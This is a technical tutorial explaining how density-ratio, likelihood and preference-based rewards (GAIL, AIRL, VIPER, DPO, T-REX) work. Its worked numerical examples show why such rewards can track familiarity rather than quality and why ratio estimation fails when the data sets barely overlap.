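# When density-based rewards track familiarity rather than quality

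## How a density ratio is turned into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a function assigns to each thing the agent does. A programmer can write that function for chess in one line, giving one point for a win and none for a loss. Driving a car or summarizing a letter has no such simple function, so researchers often have a model learn the reward from examples. A density-based reward is a learned reward that scores a behavior by how probable it is under good examples, or by how much more probable it is under good examples than under bad ones.

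People use such rewards because nobody has to write down the goal. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) observe in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that designing a correct reward is often tedious or impossible, while demonstrating the right behavior is often easy and cheap. But the formulas measure resemblance to a data set, so a clumsy copy of an expert's habits may score higher than a better method that no expert used.

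### Probabilities, densities and divergence

Suppose a robot arm has to move a mug to a shelf. In 100 runs under an expert's control, the arm carries the mug 60 times, slides it 40 times and never drops it. In 100 runs under a half-trained agent, it carries the mug 60 times, slides it 10 times and drops it 30 times. The expert's runs are the preferred data, the examples that the reward should favor, and the agent's runs are the dispreferred data they are compared with. If p is the probability of a behavior under the preferred data and q is its probability under the dispreferred data, the density ratio p/q is 1 for carrying, 4 for sliding and 0 for dropping.

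The support of a distribution is the set of behaviors to which it gives non-zero probability. Dropping the mug is in the support of q but not of p, which is a small example of support mismatch. Many behaviors, such as the angle of a joint, vary continuously, so any exact value has probability zero. For these we use a probability density, a curve whose area over any range of angles is the probability of that range. A density can exceed 1 (an angle spread evenly over half a radian has density 2), but ratios of densities work the same way as ratios of probabilities.

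The log-likelihood of a behavior is the logarithm of its probability or density under some model. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a long sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Under the expert distribution, the log-likelihood is −0.51 nats for carrying, −0.92 nats for sliding, and minus infinity for dropping.

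The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the average of log(p/q) over behaviors drawn from p. For the mug, it is 0.6 × log 1 + 0.4 × log 4, or about 0.55 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping p and q can change its value. Here, the average of log(q/p) over the agent's behaviors is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the expert never does.

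### Why a classifier recovers the ratio

People who build a reward rarely know p or q, but they have samples from each, and a classifier is enough to estimate the ratio from those samples. Suppose a classifier has to guess which set each of the 200 mug runs came from. Of the 50 runs in which the mug slides, 40 are the expert's, so the best estimate of the probability that a sliding run is the expert's is 0.8, which is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or p/(p+q).

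Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved the general version. Their paper introduced a method for generating images in which one network produces images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x comes from the preferred data. The argument takes four steps:

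1. Training raises the average of log D over preferred samples plus the average of log(1 − D) over dispreferred samples.
2. If D is free to take any value at each x, each x can be treated alone. Its contribution is p log D + q log(1 − D).
3. The slope of that expression with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D). It equals zero at D = p/(p+q), which is the maximum.
4. It follows that 1 − D = q/(p+q). Dividing gives D/(1 − D) = p/q, and so log D − log(1 − D) = log(p/q).

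The left side of the last equation is the classifier's logit, the number the network computes before a final function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The logit of a perfect discriminator is therefore the log density ratio, even though, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes, neither density is explicitly available to the model. Estimating the ratio is also simpler than estimating both densities, as Arenz and Neumann (2020) point out in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, because the ratio can be calculated from the densities but is not enough to recover them.

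The identity holds only when the two sets have equal numbers of samples. Otherwise, as Arenz and Neumann show, the logit includes an added constant, the log of the ratio of the class sizes. Nine expert samples for every agent sample would add log 9, about 2.2 nats, to every score. *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* requires q to be above zero wherever p is, since computing the ratio would otherwise mean dividing by zero.

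That 2024 paper models how variables depend on one another, but the condition holds for any ratio learned by classification. The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues leaves D undefined where both p and q are zero. A neural network still outputs a number there, but no training example constrains it.

### Rewards from a discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, carried the discriminator over from images to behavior. Their method, known as GAIL, scores state-action pairs, meaning a situation together with the action the agent takes in it. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, takes the place of the image generator. Training runs in a loop:

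1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records the resulting state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator trains on telling these pairs from the expert's.
3. A formula converts the discriminator's output for each of the agent's pairs into a reward.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more of that reward, and the loop starts again.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, separate the estimation of the ratio from the choice of formula that turns it into a reward. With D as the probability of "expert", three formulas are common, and the mug example gives them these values in nats:

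| Behavior | p | q | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the mug | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Slides the mug | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| Drops the mug | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

GAIL uses the reward −log(1 − D), where D is the probability of "expert". The original notation is easy to misread because Ho and Ermon let D stand for the probability of "agent" and treated log D as a cost to minimize. Redefining D as the probability of "expert" turns that cost into the reward −log(1 − D), which Orsini and colleagues list for GAIL, whereas *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) lists log D. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier recommended the log D form for image generation because it gives the generator a stronger signal early in training. Adversarial inverse reinforcement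 learning (AIRL) uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is the log density ratio itself.

All three formulas rise with the density ratio, so they rank the mug behaviors in the same order. But −log(1 − D) is never negative, log D is never positive, and the log ratio can be positive or negative. This difference in sign can by itself change how an agent behaves.

Sliding the mug earns the most in the table, although the expert carries it more often. The agent already carries the mug as often as the expert does, so carrying it doesn't distinguish the two. The reward depends on the agent's current behavior and changes as the agent learns. If the agent matched the expert exactly, a perfect discriminator would output 0.5 for everything, and every behavior would earn the same reward.

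### Rewards from likelihood alone

A likelihood reward drops the contrast set and uses only log p, the log-probability of the agent's behavior under a model of the preferred data. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) built one called VIPER in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to predict the next frame of expert videos and then froze it. At each step, the agent's reward is the log-probability that the frozen model assigns to the frame that follows. In the mug example, a likelihood reward reverses the order of the two successful behaviors, with carrying (−0.51) now scoring higher than sliding (−0.92).

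An agent that maximizes likelihood can behave differently from the expert. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A typical run of 1,000 flips has about 600 heads, but the single most probable run is 1,000 heads in a row, which practically never occurs. Its log-likelihood is about −511 nats, compared with −673 for any particular run with 600 heads, so an agent rewarded with log-likelihood would do best by producing heads every time.

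Escontrela and colleagues derive their remedy from the KL divergence of the agent's distribution q from the expert's p. Because log(q/p) = log q − log p, the divergence equals the average of −log p over the agent's behavior minus the entropy of q, which measures how varied that behavior is. Maximizing the likelihood reward lowers only the first term, so they add an exploration bonus that stands in for the entropy. A log-ratio reward already accounts for the entropy through its −log q term.

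### Rewards from pairwise choices

For language models the usual preferred data are responses that human raters chose over an alternative, and the dispreferred data are the responses they rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links such choices to a hidden reward r. The probability that a rater picks response A over response B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

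where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the same curve that turns a discriminator's logit into a probability. Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance. An explicit reward model has a separate output that computes r directly from the language model's internal representation of prompt and response. Training adjusts it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

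Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate output is unnecessary. They started from the standard way of using a reward model, which is to train a language model π for high reward while charging it β times its KL divergence from a frozen reference model, π_ref. The best possible π for a prompt x and response y has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

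Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains π directly on the raters' choices. With β at 0.1, suppose training makes response A 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model and response B half as probable. Their implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × log 40, about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 59%.

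Because of this cancellation, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the data do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. The denominator is the reference model's probability, unlike the denominator in adversarial imitation, and the rejected responses enter only through the training loss. The log-ratio is still used, for example in *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which writes its coefficient as 1/β.

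### Measuring familiarity, quality and memorization

Familiarity is how probable a behavior is under the data that a model trained on. A model of those data can estimate this as log-likelihood or, for text, as perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), so lower perplexity means more familiar text. For example, an average of 2 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 7.4.

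Quality has to be measured against a standard outside the reward. Simulated control tasks usually have a true reward that experimenters can hide from the agent and later use to grade it. Orsini and colleagues grade agents this way, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. For text, the standard may be a correct answer or a new human judgment. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's accuracy as the share of unseen preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher, with ties counting half.

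Escontrela and colleagues checked that VIPER gives high rewards to an expert trajectory and low rewards to a random one. The expert trajectory is both familiar and good, so this comparison cannot show whether the reward tracks familiarity or quality. Distinguishing the two requires test cases that are good but unfamiliar, or familiar but bad.

Memorization here means a high score that a behavior gets only because that example was in the training set. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure it for image classifiers as the probability of a correct label when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. Retraining without each example would take millions of runs on a data set of 50,000, so they trained a few thousand models on random subsets of 70% of the data. For each example, they then compared the models trained on it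 with the models trained without it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) extends the definition to language models and to any measure of performance. A stock phrase can be highly familiar but hardly memorized, because if one document containing it were left out of training, the model would assign it just as high a probability.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measures memorization of a preference pair by how much training on the pair raises a reward model's probability of ranking it correctly. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same model on 25 random subsets, with each pair present in 20 and held out of five. A pair that the model ranks correctly with probability 0.95 after training on it, and 0.55 otherwise, has a memorization score of 0.40. A score near zero is ambiguous because the model may rank the pair well in both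 conditions or badly in both, so they also analyze the two probabilities separately.

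## What the exact ratio measures

If a discriminator learns the density ratio p/q exactly from unlimited data, what its reward measures depends on how people collected the two data sets. If a rater sorted one collection of behaviors into good and bad, the ratio measures the rater's approval. If the good and bad examples came from different sources, the ratio also rewards resemblance to the source of the good examples. Real discriminators also have estimation error, which is a separate problem.

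### One pool, sorted by a rater

Imagine that a rater reads 2,000 answers to the same question and marks each one good or bad. The answers are of three kinds:

| Answer | Marked good | Marked bad | Share good | p | q | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 71% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| C | 350 | 680 | 34% | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

A likelihood reward, log p, ranks the answers in the order A, C, B. It puts C above B only because C is common, even though the rater rejects two thirds of the C answers and approves most of the B answers. The density ratio ranks them B, A, C, which is their order by approval rate.

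Bayes' rule shows why the two orders agree. Let m(x) be behavior x's share of the pool, s(x) the probability that the rater approves of x, and S the share of the pool that the rater approves of.

1. Among the good examples, x has the frequency p(x) = m(x) · s(x) / S.
2. Among the bad examples, it has the frequency q(x) = m(x) · (1 − s(x)) / (1 − S).
3. Dividing the first by the second cancels m(x).
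4. Taking logarithms leaves log(p/q) = log[s(x)/(1 − s(x))] + log[(1 − S)/S].

The first term on the right is the log-odds that the rater approves of x. The second term is the same for every behavior, so it can't affect a ranking. It is zero in the table because the rater approved of exactly half the answers.

An answer can be 100 times rarer than another and get the same reward, as long as the rater approves of both equally often. With a single pool, the exact ratio favors familiar behavior only if the rater does. It doesn't measure how strongly the rater approves, so a passable answer that nobody rejects scores higher than a brilliant one that a third of raters dislike.

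### Two pools

The cancellation fails when the good examples come from one pool, m1, and the bad examples from another, m2. The same steps then give

log(p/q) = log[s(x)/(1 − s(x))] + log[m1(x)/m2(x)] + constant.

The middle term is positive for behaviors that are more common in the first pool, whatever the rater thinks of them. If nobody rates anything, as when a discriminator compares an expert's demonstrations with an agent's attempts, p is m1 and q is m2, so the middle term is the whole reward.

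Suppose a developer keeps the 1,000 good answers from the table but replaces the bad ones with 1,000 answers from another language model, which writes A 10% of the time, B 10% and C 80%. The ratio for A rises from 2 to 6, while the ratio for B falls from 2.5 to 0.5. B loses first place even though no rater has changed their mind about it, because the other model writes B five times as often as it appeared among the rejected answers.

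### Choices between two answers

People rating language model answers usually choose between two instead of scoring each one. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from p and q, the score in the Bradley–Terry model is again the log of the density ratio, exactly log(p/q) up to a constant.

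We can check this with the table. The chance of drawing B as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one is 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.015. The chance of the reverse is 0.60 × 0.02, or 0.012. B is therefore the chosen answer in 56% of the pairs that contain both, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same figure when B scores log 2.5 and A scores log 2. If the rejected answers come from the other language model instead, B is chosen in only 8% of these pairs.

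Pukdee and colleagues note that developers can enforce the independence condition by producing comparisons with separate "good" and "bad" generators. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the data, but the score it recovers is the log-ratio of the two generators, which is the source term log(m1/m2). This score contains no human judgment, so it measures quality only to the extent that the generators differ in quality and in nothing else.

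The source term drops out when a rater compares two answers without considering where they came from, even if they came from different models. How often a pair appears multiplies both the chance that the first answer wins and the chance that the second does, so it cancels, just as m(x) did. The source term matters when the source decides the label, for example when a developer marks every answer from a stronger model as chosen.

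How often each pair occurs can still affect the scores when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences, for example when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases Bradley–Terry training minimizes the KL divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each occurs. The model therefore fits common pairs better than rare ones.

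### When the agent matches the expert

In adversarial imitation, the second pool is the agent's own behavior, which changes during training. Let A, B and C now be actions. The expert takes them with probabilities 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, and the agent starts at 0.30, 0.02 and 0.68. The log-ratio reward is highest for B, so the agent takes B more often. But once B makes up more than 5% of the agent's actions, its ratio drops below 1 and its reward turns negative. The reward stops changing the agent's behavior only when the agent takes all three actions exactly as often as the expert. The agent therefore ends up taking B 5% of the time, even if B is the best action.

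At that point every action earns the same reward, so an untrained agent trained on this final reward would learn nothing. For this reason Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

Their own method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s. The program can already compute this number, so the discriminator only has to learn f. When the agent matches the expert, D must still equal one half, so f must equal log π(a|s), which is then also the expert's log-probability for that action. Unlike D, f differs from one action to another and can serve as a reward after training.

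Fu and colleagues show that this f is the expert's advantage function, which measures how much more future reward an action brings than the expert can expect from that situation overall. Their result assumes that the expert's probability of taking an action grows exponentially with the action's advantage, so more frequent actions are better. But if the expert in the example takes C out of habit, f is still log 0.35 for C and log 0.05 for B, so it ranks C above B, just as a likelihood reward does.

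The exact ratio also fails to reward good behavior that no expert showed. Suppose a fourth action, D, works better than the other three, and the agent tries it 1% of the time. The expert never takes D, so its ratio is zero and it earns as little as dropping the mug did, or as any disastrous action that the expert never takes.

### Why the most probable sequence is not typical

Likelihood rewards have a further problem with long sequences. In the weighted-coin example of Escontrela and colleagues, a run of 1,000 heads has a log-likelihood of −511 nats and a particular run with 600 heads has one of −673 nats, so the first run is about 10^70 times as probable as the second.

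But only one run consists entirely of heads, while roughly 10^291 runs have exactly 600 heads. Runs with between 570 and 630 heads account for about 95% of the probability. So a typical run is one of a huge number of runs that are each improbable. Log-likelihood scores each run separately, regardless of how many others resemble it. Similarly, Escontrela and colleagues note that the most likely image under a model of handwritten digits is often an empty background, even though the training set has no empty images.

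A contrast set does not necessarily help. If the contrast is a fair coin, each head adds 0.18 nats to the log-ratio and each tail subtracts 0.22. The run of 1,000 heads still scores highest, at 182 nats, compared with 20 for a run with 600 heads.

The result changes when the contrast set consists of the agent's own runs. An agent that always produces heads gives the all-heads run a probability of 1, so log q is zero and the log-ratio is −511. An agent that copies the coin scores zero on every run, which is the highest average any agent can reach. VIPER's exploration bonus serves the same purpose.

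### What rankings add

Demonstrations show how often an expert does something. A ranking of demonstrations also shows which ones are better, and a reward learned from it can favor behavior that no one demonstrated. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced one such method, T-REX, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes the learned reward.

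T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, learning from ranked demonstrations by half-trained agents, 12 for most games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration and 0.28 for GAIL. The comparison with GAIL is weak evidence that rankings help, since earlier work had found that adversarial methods fail on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations. Beating the best demonstration is stronger evidence, because T-REX's only information about quality came from the order of the demonstrations.

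T-REX sometimes learned the wrong reward. It scored zero in Hero, where the best demonstration had 13,235 points, and in Pong its reward favored long games without a clear winner. But it tolerated errors in the rankings. When paid workers ranked the runs from videos, they ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

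*Ranking-Based Reward Extrapolation without Rankings* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) supplied theory for these results. A reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still score two other policies equally, even though one is far worse. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any demonstration optimal, though a single ranked pair is enough to rule it out.

They also show that the trained agent is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy by more than the sum of two quantities. The first measures how far the trained agent's behavior is from the best policy's. The second is 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the second quantity alone is 2, so the condition is hard to meet when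 the demonstrator is nearly optimal.

Their own method, D-REX, ranks runs without a rater. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, adds random actions to the copy's behavior, and ranks runs with more random actions lower. The information about quality comes from the assumption that random actions make performance worse.

### What the implicit reward recovers

In DPO, the information about quality comes from raters' choices, and the reward is β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues proved that this implicit reward can represent any reward behind those choices, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. They assume that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, that β is positive, and that the trained model can take the form of any distribution. To recover the reward from data, the raters must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the comparisons must link all the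 responses to a prompt. The derivation of DPO already gives β log(π*/π_ref) = r − β log Z(x), where r is the raters' reward and π* is the best possible model. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. The training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so π* is the unique optimum.
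2. Adding a term that depends only on the prompt to r leaves π* unchanged, because Z(x) absorbs it.
3. Only one log-ratio can belong to each reward. If two of them differed by f(x), one model's probabilities would equal the other's times exp(f(x)/β). Both sets add up to one, so f(x) must be zero.
4. A model that reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly has the right difference in reward between any two responses. Its log-ratio must therefore be r − β log Z(x).

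Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, and the raters give them rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With β at 1, the optimal model writes A 69% of the time, B 16% and C 15%. The implicit rewards are 0.15, 1.15 and −0.85. Each is 0.85 lower than the raters' reward, so the gaps between them match the raters' exactly. The optimal model still writes A most often, so ranking by its log-probabilities would put A first. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities removes the effect of familiarity and puts B first.

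This result applies to whole responses. For a single token, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the log-ratio equals the token's reward plus the change in the expected value of the rest of the response. A token that earns no reward itself can therefore score well if it begins a promising sentence. Over a complete response, these changes add up to a constant for the prompt, so the summed log-ratio equals the total reward up to that constant.

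### Preference optimization as ratio matching

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, restate DPO without a reward or a Z(x). For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the optimal model satisfies

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × [P(y over y′)/P(y′ over y)]^(1/β).

The last bracket contains the raters' odds of choosing y. In the numerical case, B's reward is one point higher than A's, so the odds are e to the power of 1, or about 2.7. The reference model writes B one twelfth as often as A, and multiplying the odds by one twelfth gives 0.23, the ratio of 16% to 69%. With β at 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power, and the optimal model would write B about 1,800 times as often as A. β therefore determines how strongly the reference model's probabilities affect the trained model's output, although they cancel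 in its implicit reward.

Training can then aim to match the model's ratio to the ratio in the data. Kim and colleagues measure the gap with a Bregman divergence. They draw the tangent to a convex curve at one value and measure how far the curve lies above it at the other. They call the resulting family of losses Bregman preference optimization. One choice of curve gives DPO, and others give new losses. They prove that every loss in the family has the same optimum if the model is flexible enough. The choice of curve only changes how much weight each training pair receives.

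The choice matters in practice because models often miss the optimum through limited capacity or imperfect training. In a dialogue experiment with Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, members of the family produced responses that were more varied than DPO's and that GPT-4 preferred more often. Exact recovery cannot explain this difference because it would make all the trained models identical.

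The target ratio reflects whatever judgments people express in the labels. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to safety by multiplying the ratio by a factor that depends on which of the two responses a label marks as unsafe. This lets the optimal model favor a safe response that raters found less helpful.

### Preference optimization as imitation

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, interpret the same training as imitation of the chosen responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure of fitting a reward model to raters' choices and then using it to train a language model. In their account, the reward is log(π_chosen/π_ref), where π_chosen is the distribution of chosen responses. With β at 1, the optimal model is π_ref multiplied by π_chosen/π_ref, which equals π_chosen.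 If 5% of the chosen responses are of kind B, this model will produce such responses 5% of the time, however good they are.

Xiao and colleagues build on this idea with direct imitation learning (DIL), a method that estimates the ratio without the Bradley–Terry model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved 46% before preference training, 39% after DPO and 49% after DIL. They attribute the gain partly to DIL lowering the probability of the chosen responses less than DPO does.

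The derivation of DPO as a special case depends on treating the rejected responses as samples from the reference model, whereas in a rated data set they are the ones raters judged worse. This treatment is reasonable when a developer contrasts good examples with arbitrary output from the reference model, but the ratio then compares two sources of responses and doesn't include raters' judgments.

With a real rater, the two accounts predict different results. Suppose the reference model's output is the 2,000 answers from the first table, with the good and bad ones paired at random. This pool is 45% A, 3.5% B and 51.5% C. Pure imitation would match the shares among the good answers, which are 60% A, 5% B and 35% C. Exact DPO with β at 1 would multiply each share in the pool by p/q and rescale them to add up to one. The model would then write A 72% of the time, B 7% and C 21%, moving past the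 shares in the chosen answers and further toward what the rater approves of.

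## Estimation error when the two data sets are far apart

A discriminator trains on a finite sample of preferred and dispreferred examples. When the two samples barely overlap, many functions separate them equally well, and most of these are far from the true density ratio.

### Perfect separation with the wrong ratio

Suppose a robot puts a mug down on a shelf, and x is the mug's distance in centimeters to the right of a mark. The preferred examples follow a normal distribution centered at +3 and the dispreferred ones a normal distribution centered at −3, both with variance 1. The log density ratio is then a straight line through zero:

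log(p/q) = −(x − 3)²/2 + (x + 3)²/2 = 6x.

Its average over the preferred data is 6 × 3, so the KL divergence of p from q is 18 nats.

A logistic regression classifier, whose logit is a slope times x plus a constant, has the right form for this problem. With unlimited data it would find the slope of 6. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) uses an example of this kind to show what happens with less data. Each sample has a chance of about 1 in 740 of landing on the wrong side of zero. If we draw 100 samples from each distribution, the chance that all 200 land on the correct side is 0.99865 to the power of 200, or 76%. The two sets are perfectly separable at least that often, since another cutoff sometimes works when zero doesn't.

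Once the sets are separable, a steeper slope always gives a lower training loss. Suppose the preferred sample closest to zero lies at 0.5. It adds log(1 + e⁻³), about 0.05, to the loss with a slope of 6, and about 10⁻¹³ with a slope of 60. The other samples also fit better, so no finite slope minimizes the loss, and the learned slope depends on when training stops. With a slope of 60, the classifier estimates the log-ratio at x = 3 as 180 nats, ten times the true value, but it sorts the training samples no better than the correct classifier.

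Overlap between the samples would keep the slope down, but it becomes rare very quickly as the centers move apart:

| Centers | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a sample on the wrong side | Chance that all 200 are on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 2 | 1 in 6 | about 0% |
| ±2 | 8 | 1 in 44 | 1% |
| ±3 | 18 | 1 in 740 | 76% |
| ±4 | 32 | 1 in 32,000 | 99.4% |
| ±5 | 50 | 1 in 3.5 million | 99.99% |

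Choi and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed to keep the slope from growing without bound increases exponentially with the square of the distance between the centers of the two data sets.

In one dimension, any positive slope at least ranks the behaviors correctly, but in two dimensions the ranking can also be wrong. Choi and colleagues trained a classifier on normal distributions centered at (0, 0) and (3, 3), and its log-ratios were visibly inaccurate. The true log-ratio is 9 − 3x₁ − 3x₂, so the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) should get the same score. A classifier that weighted the first coordinate twice as heavily as the second would misclassify 2.2% of samples, compared with 1.7% for the correct one, but it would rank (0, 1) above (1, 0). If its weights were also inflated, the gap between the two points' scores could be many nats.

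### The density-chasm experiments

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this failure the density-chasm problem. An unsuitable model or poor optimization can also produce bad estimates, so they ruled out both in an experiment. The two distributions were normal with the same mean, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other a million times narrower. The classifier had a single parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly. A grid search found the parameter value with the lowest loss, but even with 10,000 samples from each distribution, that value was far from the correct one.

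Over the range Rhodes and colleagues tested, error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. If going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 removes one unit of error, removing the next unit requires increasing the total to 100,000. They saw the same pattern with other common loss functions.

They also tested normal distributions with up to 320 dimensions, where they could calculate the true divergence. A single classifier became severely inaccurate above about 20 nats, though this figure is only a rule of thumb. By the standard formula, the KL divergence of the narrow curve from the wide one is about 13 nats, and in the two-dimensional case of Choi and colleagues it is 9. But high-dimensional data sets can easily be hundreds of nats apart, as Rhodes and colleagues point out, and then the exact threshold hardly matters.

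### How many samples are enough

Two theorems explain why the required number of samples grows exponentially. The first concerns importance sampling, which estimates an average over p from samples of q by weighting each sample by p/q. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) that this takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of p from q. For the mug on the shelf, KL is 18, so the estimate needs about exp(18), or 66 million, samples.

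The average of p/q over the dispreferred distribution is exactly 1, so it is a convenient check on an estimated ratio. But with 100 dispreferred samples centered at −3, the average of the true ratio is typically around 0.0005, because almost all of that average of 1 comes from samples near +3, and 100 draws almost never include one.

The estimate of 66 million samples is rough because the theorem leaves a margin that depends on how much the log-ratio varies over the preferred data. Here the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 6 nats, and moving the estimate by that much in either direction gives a range of 160,000 to 26 billion samples. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives a similar minimum by a different method, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) replaces the two-sided estimate with a single necessary and sufficient condition.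 All three works show how hard it is to use a ratio that is already known, and they don't cover the additional task of learning it from samples.

The second theorem deals with unknown distributions. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, asked how large a KL divergence anyone can confirm from N samples of q, even with complete knowledge of p. Their answer is log N nats, and the proof is short:

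1. Mix a little of p into q, so that each draw comes from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise.
2. The mixture's density is everywhere at least p/N. The ratio of p to the mixture therefore never exceeds N, and the KL divergence is at most log N.
3. With probability of at least 1/4, a set of N draws from the mixture includes none from p. Such a set looks exactly like N draws from q.
4. A method that reported more than log N for samples from q would therefore often report too much for samples from the mixture, so its lower bound wouldn't be reliable.

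With 100 samples, such a method can confirm a divergence of at most 4.6 nats. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for the usual case in which both distributions are known only from samples.

These limits apply to methods that make no assumptions about the distributions. Someone who knew that both mug distributions were normal with variance 1 could estimate the slope by subtracting one sample mean from the other. With 100 samples from each, the estimate of the true slope of 6 would have a standard error of 0.14. In this case, modeling the two densities separately works far better than training a classifier. McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that has no guarantee but can give realistic values for large divergences.

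More recent error bounds rely on assumptions about the ratio. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) studies an estimator based on the squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The estimator is the function g that minimizes the average of 1/√g over preferred samples plus the average of √g over dispreferred ones. Each x contributes p/√g + q√g to this sum, which is smallest when g equals p/q.

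They prove that a neural network estimator's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(2s+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of samples and s measures how smooth the true ratio is. If s is 1, halving the error takes eight times as much data, which is far better than exponential growth. But the proof assumes that the ratio has an upper limit and stays above some positive number. The ratio for the mugs, e^(6x), does neither. The bound also averages the error over the dispreferred data, so the estimate can be poor for behaviors that are rare there, including the good ones a reward should identify.

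### Memorization inside the estimator

A flexible model can get the ratio wrong even when the two distributions overlap well. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato and Teshima, 2020) describes train-loss hacking, in which a network lowers its loss by giving huge ratios to the preferred training examples themselves.

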